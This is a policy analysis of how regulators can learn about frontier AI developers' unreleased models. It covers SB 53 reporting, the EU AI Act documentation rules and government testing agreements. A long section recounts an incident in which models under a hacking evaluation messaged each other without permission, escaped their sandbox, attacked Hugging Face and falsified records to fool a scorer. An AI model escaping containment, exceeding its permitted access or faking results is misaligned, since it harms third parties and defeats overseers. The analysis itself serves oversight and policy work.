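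The summaries also create a dated record, so if an internal model later causes serious harm, the Attorney General can compare what the company knew with what it told Cal OES. Even a vague summary requires someone at the company to put a conclusion about internal risk in writing, knowing that a materially false one could lead to a penalty. This is a worthwhile start for a state that previously had no routine reports on internal models.

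But in its findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes the reports mandatory for large developers but doesn't standardise the summaries. Days before the bill passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. The state could require every company to report when it finished training its most capable internal model, how much compute it used and how the model scored on a few common tests, while still letting companies decide how to test for danger and manage risk.

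These facts are commercially sensitive, as companies would object, but Cal OES already has a confidential channel for receiving them. Cal OES designs that channel, so it could add a form with such questions now. It probably couldn't penalise a company for leaving the answers blank, because SB 53 doesn't expressly let it decide what a summary must contain.

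## What governments learned from OpenAI's July 2026 testing incident

SB 53 has another confidential channel besides the internal-use summary. Frontier developers must report *critical safety incidents* to Cal OES, whether or not they had assessed the risk beforehand. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. This was the best opportunity so far for a government to learn about a powerful unreleased model through an incident-reporting rule, but Cal OES concluded that SB 53's rule did not apply.

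### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gives a model flawed software and asks it to use a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and ran the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible. Without being told to, copies of the models that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat the test.

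Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models in training leave each other unauthorised messages and reach the internet | One team inside OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
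| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails | Security leaders, who did not realise what the messages meant |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder but not whose it was |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but still not whose model it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
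| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish detailed reports | The public |

OpenAI staff had therefore seen warning signs about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had obtained any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, after an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that the attacker was its own model. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

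KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and recognised the work of an autonomous agent. But Hugging Face could not tell that an unreleased model was responsible for the attack, and the public learned this only because OpenAI disclosed it.

Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, from May, in which its agents had hijacked a German website. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped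 from tests or faked results.

Such incidents are a poor guide to which company is ahead. KQED points out that a developer may have had incidents even if it has disclosed none. The number of public cases depends on what each company's models can do, but also on how well the company contains them, how closely it monitors them and how much it discloses.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

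California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, but only California's law was in force in July. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the definition with what the public then knew. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
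|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known injury and limited financial damage | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no known injury followed | No |
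| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Each element is open to argument | Unclear |

The deception element looks stronger now than it did in July, when Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review, found that the models had researched at length how to falsify the records of their own work. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked results, all small trials of the technique. The models were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read the records. It is debatable whether a scorer counts as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring", but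 checking a model's work is at least close to monitoring it.

The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, so it is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think an attack on a real company probably falls outside the exclusion.

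They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. The damage was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions. But SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks as one route to catastrophic risk, and the July attack was of that kind, though it did far less harm than the law's definition requires. The fourth category covers increased risk, not harm already done, so the limited damage does not show that the element is unmet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

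Cal OES took the narrower view. At an Assembly committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that legislators did not intend companies to report every security breach involving an AI developer. That is a good reason not to require reports of every stolen password, but a weaker answer to critics who want to hear about unreleased models that attack other companies without instructions. Snow also spoke 16 days before the evidence of falsified records became public.

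A report to Cal OES might have added little anyway, since it could have been shorter than the account already on OpenAI's website. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Companies have 15 days from discovery to report, so if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement.

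### What the invited reviewers could examine

Most of the independent evidence comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom OpenAI let into its offices for six days in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged. The researchers found that about 1,200 model copies had joined the exchange and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

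OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers looked almost entirely at events from 7 July onward. That excluded the activity in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's investigation and planned fixes. They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

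OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the review. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

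The August reports revealed a fair amount about the unreleased model. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on it, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself, among other things, and only a few employees used it. OpenAI called it a "pre-release" model in July but said in August that it had never intended to release it. The public also learned of a second internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, that had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

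OpenAI described the main model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. If "scale" refers to size or training compute, the model's extra ability probably came mostly from training methods, and a compute threshold misses that kind of advantage. OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model from the reviewers' report, citing intellectual property.

It is still hard to say how far ahead the unreleased model was. Hundreds of copies worked together for days and achieved things none could have managed alone, and OpenAI had turned off the usual hacking safeguards. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the main break-in techniques. The 95% share depends partly on how many copies of each model OpenAI had started. OpenAI locked the unreleased model away after the incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it or compare it with its predecessor or a rival. They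 also did not investigate whether it would have helped produce later commercial models, for example by generating their training data. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

### What officials obtained by asking

On 3 August, soon after OpenAI's announcement, an Iowa-led coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

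The answers that have become public contain little new information. Rep. Casar had asked OpenAI for logs. In its reply of 31 August, OpenAI sent none and referred him to its blog post, a conference presentation and the outside review, all already public. Casar called the reply "insufficient" in a letter his office published.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went furthest. His office opened an investigation, issued subpoenas and sued OpenAI in mid-November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, and then obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

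According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No reporting rule had revealed that number. The count doesn't show how serious the failures were, and it could include many trivial cases or several as serious as the one at Hugging Face. The complaint says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

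The complaint also alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced than the models currently on the market". Here a state government is alleging something very close to a hidden lead, though it compares OpenAI's internal models with released products, not with competitors' internal models. The claim should carry limited weight because the allegations rest on "information and belief" and the Attorney General has an interest in making the danger sound serious.

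The first page of the complaint relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and does not mention SB 53. These laws let the state investigate conduct that the reporting rule doesn't cover, but the state must first learn of that conduct. It learned of this incident because Hugging Face had noticed an intruder and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. Some officials may have learned more in private, since OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

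### What a wider duty would have shown

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support as a bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents. OpenAI would define such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

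The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits that definition. Some of the activity in May might also fit, because by then OpenAI's agents had used other people's exposed passwords to create material on Hugging Face's site. The messages the agents left for each other inside OpenAI would not fit. Compulsory monitoring might have helped the company notice the problem earlier, but a government learns nothing from it unless the company must also report what it finds. The proposal, as reported, is much clearer about monitoring than about reporting.

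Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who argues that such requirements could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that they may be necessary. A rule this costly would probably exempt small developers, so it could miss a hidden lead if one of them had the secret method.

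Arnold and Llerena propose changing what companies have to report. Companies would have to report loss of control, deception, security failures, and unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities in a dangerous field, even if nobody was hurt. Regulators would be able to revise these categories over time and would have powers to investigate.

Such a rule could have alerted California before the attack, depending on when the 15 days began. If the period started at the end of May, when a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet, Cal OES would have heard by about mid-June. If it started with the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, a day after the break-in began. OpenAI could argue for an even later date, because the staff who saw the first signs did not understand them.

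Arnold and Llerena also want the reports to contain more information, including how the models differed from public ones in their safeguards and access to tools, and what developers still do not know about the models' abilities. From full answers, Cal OES would have learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability and roughly how it differed from GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers would not have included the training method or a comparison with Anthropic's or Google's internal models. A model that was far ahead in mathematics or AI research but never misbehaved would still produce no incident to report.

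Because incidents are an erratic source of information, Arnold and Llerena also recommend regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum standards for the risk assessments behind them. Without those standards, a company could avoid reporting by testing less. They also suggest letting companies submit some information anonymously and in aggregate, so that those that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage. This could make companies more candid, but, as with any industry-wide total, governments could not tell from it which company was ahead.

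State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have fallen under SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, so reviewers would not have needed OpenAI's invitation. But an audit could still have come months after the attack, and its usefulness for detecting a lead would have depended on whether auditors examined the models themselves or only the company's safety procedures.

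None of these changes appears to have become law. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the Legislature could act in time. Lawmakers were still calling for new safeguards at a hearing in late October, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review concerns the definitions of frontier models and developers, so the Legislature would have to amend the law to change which incidents companies must report.

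## Training methods, trade secrets and know-how

A training method rarely causes an incident by itself, so companies have little reason to describe one in incident reports or risk summaries. The EU's rules, however, require any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to document how it trained the model, and the AI Office can ask to see that documentation.

### The technical file

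The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the provider's file to describe the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The provider must also document the data, compute, training time and energy used. Providers of systemic-risk models must add their evaluation results and, where applicable, a detailed description of how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. On paper, these requirements meet the condition on method far better than anything in the American laws.

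The detail can vary with "the size and risk profile of the model". The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories of the Code's transparency chapter may use, recommends a length or precision for most entries. These are the ones that bear on methods:

| Entry | What the company writes for the AI Office | Recommended length or minimum precision |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General type, such as a transformer | 20 words |
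| Model design | Key specifications, with rationale and assumptions | 100 words |
| Training process | Main stages, techniques, and what the model optimises for | 400 words |
| Decision rationale | How and why the company made its key choices in training | 200 words |
| Obtaining and selecting data | Methods, including any models that generated synthetic data | 300 words |
| Data curation | Cleaning, filtering and augmentation | 300 words |
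| Size | Number of parameters and amount of data | Two significant figures |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | One significant figure |
| Training compute | Total operations, and how the company measured them | Two significant figures |
| Inference compute | Operations needed for a benchmark task that the company describes | Two significant figures |

A company can name a technique in 600 words on its training process and rationale, but it can hardly explain it. The Commission's sample entry sets a low standard. It describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict text using the common optimiser Adam, and then trains on human preferences. Alder and Birch could both submit that. OpenAI could truthfully describe its 2025 work on grading mathematical proofs as "reinforcement learning on problems whose answers have no single correct form". An official would learn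 which problem OpenAI had worked on, but not how it solved it.

A company's rationale for its training methods may be more useful than a description of them. For example, a company that explains why it used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training reveals where it expects progress to come from.

Customers who build products on the model also receive the architecture, a range for the number of parameters and the account of data curation, but not the training process, the rationale or the compute. A company whose lead comes partly from better data filtering therefore has good reason to describe its filtering vaguely.

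Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office gets the file only on request. Officials have to state a legal basis and a purpose, and can ask only for entries strictly necessary for their work at the time. They can request information beyond the form if their tasks require it. The AI Office made its first requests in August 2026, and the reported subjects did not include training methods.

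A signatory must have the file ready when it places the model on the market, so a model that never reaches the market may have no file. The signatory must also update the file and keep old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. If officials asked for the file in 2030, they could therefore work out how a company got ahead in 2026.

xAI and Meta did not sign the transparency chapter, so they don't have to use the form, but their files must still contain what Annex XI requires.

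### The public summary of training content

Every provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, mainly for copyright holders and others with rights in the data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is designed to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Providers report the size of their text data in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Models trained on 11 trillion and 60 trillion tokens would fall in the same range, so nobody could work out training compute from the answer.

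One question concerns unreleased models. If a company trained a model directly on another model's outputs, it must name that other model if it is on the market. If the company used its own unreleased model, it must give some information about it, including a general description of its training data where rights holders need one. An outsider could learn from a public document that an unreleased model exists and was used to train a product. SB 53 does not require companies to publish this information.

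The question is narrow, though. Suppose Birch uses an unreleased model to write worked solutions for training a new model, remove bad pages from the training data, and redesign the training code. Only the worked solutions have to appear in the summary, even though the redesigned code might contribute far more to Birch's lead. Birch also doesn't have to reveal how capable the unreleased model is, and the summary is due only when the new model reaches the market.

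### Redactions in California

California's SB 53 does not require companies to describe their training methods, publicly or confidentially. It lets them redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

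Developers don't have to include their methods in the public report, so the right to redact matters more for findings about capability. If a risk assessment showed that Birch's model was unusually good at AI research, Birch might call the result a trade secret and remove it from the report. The Attorney General could seek the unredacted version in an investigation, but SB 53 doesn't expressly entitle Cal OES to a copy.

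The redaction clause does not cover the confidential internal-use summaries, but a company has little need to redact them because it can write them without mentioning its methods.

### Confidentiality, leaks and theft

In Europe, a company can't refuse a lawful request for information merely because the answer contains a trade secret. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the officials who receive the information to protect trade secrets and source code, keep the data secure, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. They may request only what is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. Margoni and King (2026) note that Article 78 is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, and conclude that neither secrecy nor transparency takes absolute priority.

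The AI Office couldn't justify a request just by wanting to know which company is ahead. But it could reasonably argue that it needs to know roughly what the most advanced models can do, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with them. This justifies asking for test scores and compute more easily than asking for a technique. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 ruling by Germany's Federal Supreme Court that disclosure of trade secrets in a competition case must be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". That ruling doesn't govern the AI Act, but a company could similarly argue that officials don't need to know its technique if they can measure its advantage from less sensitive figures.

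The duty to delete can also make a lasting lead harder to detect. Such a lead shows up across several generations of models, and officials who have deleted last year's file may need a new legal reason to ask for it again.

Companies can also object that thieves would target any file on their methods, and that an office holding such files from every leading developer would be a better target than any single company. The European Commission has had breaches. Bloomberg's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reported a 24 March 2026 attack on the Commission's cloud account, months after another incident that might have exposed some staff details. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the stolen data related to websites of up to 71 clients, 42 of them inside the Commission. The criminal group ShinyHunters published about 92 gigabytes of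 the data four days after the attack. The Commission said that its internal systems were unaffected, and neither Bloomberg nor CERT-EU mentions files from AI companies. The breach is evidence that the Commission can lose data, but it doesn't show that the Commission would lose files on companies' methods.

How much a thief would gain depends on what officials hold. A 400-word entry on the training process is worth little compared with a model's weights, but source code, which the AI Office can also demand, could be worth a great deal. A rival's engineer might still learn more from a short entry than an official could, because someone already choosing between ten ideas would save months by learning which one had worked.

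Charnock and colleagues recommend tiered access, in which the public gets only summaries, and this would reduce the risk. For the most valuable material, officials could read the file at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face incident worked inside OpenAI in a similar way.

The EU AI Act offers a precedent by having police, immigration and asylum authorities that build certain high-risk AI systems keep the technical file on their premises. Only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it, but they can demand a copy, so its contents may still leave the building.

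The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines. Under it, AI companies normally send documents digitally, but an accused company's outside lawyers and experts may have to read the Commission's unredacted file in a reading room at the Commission's premises. Having officials read companies' files at the companies' own premises would be a modest extension of that idea, though officials couldn't then easily compare one company's file with another's.

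### Estimating an advantage without learning the method

Officials can learn that a company has better methods without learning what they are. Since E = A × C, they need only the company's training compute, C, and the compute that published methods would need to reach the same test score. Call the second figure C_pub. Then

A = C_pub / C.

Suppose a company called Dogwood reports that it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, and the model performs as well as one trained with published methods on 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Then A is 3. If the compute needed by published methods keeps halving every eight months, they will match Dogwood's current efficiency in about 13 months. Officials would have a rough idea of how large Dogwood's advantage is and how long it might last, without Dogwood having to disclose its technique.

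For a systemic-risk model on the European market, the AI Office should already have most of what it needs for this calculation. The company's notification gives the model's compute, and its Model Report describes the capabilities. Cal OES couldn't do the same, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to report compute.

The form can also show roughly how the company divided its compute between pre-training and other work. A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of data needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, using the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D. If the company reports a total of 10^26 FLOP, the remaining 4 × 10^25 probably went into later training or synthetic data. This estimate works badly for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, or that train on the same data several times.

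C_pub is the hardest figure to get. Officials would need a baseline of models whose developers have published both their methods and their compute, and would have to test them all in the same way. There may be no such models at the frontier, in which case officials must extrapolate from weaker ones. Small errors then matter a lot. Suppose scores on a test rise by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. An error of two points changes C_pub by a factor of about 1.6. Dogwood's own compute figure might also be wrong by 30%. With both errors at their worst, A could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6.8, and the lead could be from four months to almost two years. An estimate of 3 would still be decent evidence of some advantage, but officials could conclude very little from an estimate of 1.5.

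Even an accurate estimate might not point to a secret technique, because Dogwood may just have better data. A rival might be able to match that advantage by licensing the same archive, which it couldn't do with a technique it didn't know about. The form's entries on data could help officials tell the difference. The estimate would also be too high if Dogwood's training data included the test questions, since the model would then score well without being more capable. To avoid this, officials would need questions that no company had seen.

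Distillation could account for the whole result. Suppose Dogwood trained its model on answers from a parent model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The Commission's guidelines let Dogwood leave the parent's training out of its total. If officials add it back, the total is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what published methods would have needed, and A falls to 1. No share of the parent's compute is obviously the right one to count, so officials could conclude only that A was between 1 and 3. They might find the parent listed in the entry on synthetic data, but a company that had secretly distilled a rival's model would be unlikely to list it there.

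Compute spent while the model is running raises a similar difficulty, because C leaves it out. If Dogwood's model had hours for each question and the baseline models had minutes, some or all of the threefold gap might come from the extra time. Giving every model the same computing budget would fix this. On the form, Dogwood could report the compute needed to generate 100,000 tokens, but officials would also need to know how many tokens the model had used on the test.

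Weak testing usually makes a lead look smaller than it is. If the testers ran Dogwood's model poorly and it scored only as well as published methods would at 1.5 × 10^26, A would appear to be 1.5. If the model answered nearly every question correctly, the test would give only a minimum for A. A lead looks too large if a company prepares its own model carefully and runs the baseline models carelessly, so officials have good reason not to rely on the company's scores.

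Because the estimate can be wrong in so many ways, it is best used as a signal to investigate further. If it stayed high after officials had used fresh questions and equal computing budgets and searched for a parent model, they would have a specific reason to ask about the training process. That reason would also help them state the purpose that the Code requires.

### Know-how that documents leave out

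Even if the AI Office obtained everything a company has written down, including its training code, it would still lack some of what makes the company good at training models. Researchers who study science call this *tacit knowledge*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In 1995 they published a study of nuclear weapons design, where several countries had tried to copy a working device from written descriptions.

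In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American plutonium bomb, with measurements and a detailed account of the design. Even with this excellent description, the Soviet Union took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original, as MacKenzie and Spinardi explain in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. MacKenzie adds in *Knowing Machines* that when Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people, someone asked him why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

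British scientists had worked on the American atomic bomb project, and afterwards wrote a manual from memory. Building their own copy of the bomb took five years. They could list its components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. They never found a way to cast the explosive charges in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

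These cases don't isolate the effect of know-how. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and the British project was short of skilled staff. MacKenzie also acknowledges that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if people could learn the necessary skills only from someone who already had them.

Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a weapons programme without the know-how will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't necessarily stop. He cites Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two tests failed even though its designers had access to all the written knowledge from the start. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because they had also deliberately tried new materials. Dennis also observes that know-how can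 become routine. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories can now buy a machine to do it.

AI methods are probably easier to copy than bombs. A company can transfer its code perfectly, and an engineer can often repeat a small experiment overnight. Documents are therefore more informative to a regulator, and more useful to a thief, than the nuclear cases would suggest. But full-scale training runs are too expensive to repeat often, so few people have much experience of them. That experience is part of why some researchers are so sought after, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Google spent more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai. In June 2026 he announced he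 was leaving for OpenAI.

### What a regulator could record instead

A regulator could keep a register of senior researchers' moves. In June 2026 it would have listed Shazeer's move to OpenAI and, two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper's announcement that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. The press reported both, so a register would be more useful for tracking less famous researchers. It would not show what the researchers knew or whether a new employer could use that knowledge. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that work together, so one person may take only part of a team's ability with them. A government that tracked scientists' jobs would also face privacy objections.

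Records of experiments would reveal more of a company's know-how. A company could report how many large experiments it had run, how much compute they had used and how many it had abandoned. These totals would show how much experience the company had, but not whether it had learned from it. A list of failed ideas would be much more informative, and companies would strongly resist disclosing it because rivals could use it to avoid repeating the same failures.

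Officials could also ask a company to submit a sealed forecast of a model's test scores before a large training run, then compare the forecast with the result. A company that predicted well over several runs would probably understand its methods, whatever they were. But it might also just be cautious, since results are easiest to predict when a company tries nothing new.

Interviews could add some of what the files omit, as when METR spoke to about 15 Anthropic employees. But the interviewer would need enough expertise to recognise an important answer, and researchers can't always explain their own judgement. Regulators also can't count on employees to volunteer the information. SB 53 protects *covered employees*, those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude many of the researchers who devise training methods. Protected reports must also concern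 a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, so a report merely that a company is far ahead of a competitor would not be protected.

Neither the EU's documentation form nor SB 53 requires a register of moves, a list of failed experiments or a forecast. Repeated estimates of A might substitute for these. If Dogwood's figure stayed near 3 over several models while published methods kept improving, the company would have some lasting source of advantage, whether in its code, data or staff. The estimates would miss any idea not yet used in a finished model. They would also be slow to show a loss, because Dogwood's latest model would score just as well after the team that built it had left.

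## Confidential testing by safety institutes and security agencies

Officials who can run a model themselves don't have to rely on the company's description of it. The United States and Britain both do this by agreement with developers. For about 15 months, the United States also required companies to report large training runs, including planned ones.

### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden created that rule in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Its text, on the government site govinfo, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to. These are broadly trained models that could also seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. Companies had to report:

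- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, exploiting software flaws or copying itself

The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total power. A cluster that size could complete a 10^26 training run in under 12 days at full speed, so officials would have known where such a run could take place even if nobody had told them about it. The duty held regardless of revenue or release, so it would have covered Cedar, which had $5 billion in investment and no sales, and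 a model that Cedar never meant to sell.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed making the reports quarterly. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company filing on 15 April would have listed everything it planned to do until 15 October. BIS would then have sent it detailed questions and given it 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It promised to keep the answers confidential.

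The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president study whether American industry can support national defence. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) notes that BIS wanted to know whether the defence industry would have internationally competitive models. BIS also wanted to know how many companies were developing these models and what the models were like. Comparing companies was therefore much closer to the purpose of this rule than to that of SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

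The rule was weaker at revealing secret methods. It required companies to report on training activities, security, red-team results and other safety matters, but not on efficiency. BIS could have added questions, but a company with a secret method efficient enough to keep its training below 10^26 operations could have reported nothing.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). A further order directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the old one that conflicted with the new administration's policy (Federal Register, 2025). The quarterly rule was still a proposal. The government kept whatever companies had reported in the 2024 survey, but BIS acknowledged that year that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The survey answers can reveal little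 about who is ahead in late 2026.

### The institutes' agreements

CAISI cannot require a company to give it a model. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The three newer agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from May 2026.

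NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements let CAISI, which is part of NIST, test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

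This makes CAISI better placed than Cal OES or the AI Office to see a hidden lead. It can run the same tests on unreleased models from five large developers, and NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements. But NIST's announcement sets no date by which access must begin, and it doesn't mention training compute, methods, or any duty to submit a company's best model. If Alder gave CAISI its strongest research model and Birch gave it only its next product, CAISI could rank the two companies in the wrong order.

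AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. As a trusted testing partner, it can switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. It publishes results for named models and describes broader progress in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2023, for example, models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and they now complete more than 40%.

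### What AISI's tests found

AISI tests hacking ability in two ways. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a *cyber range*, it has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

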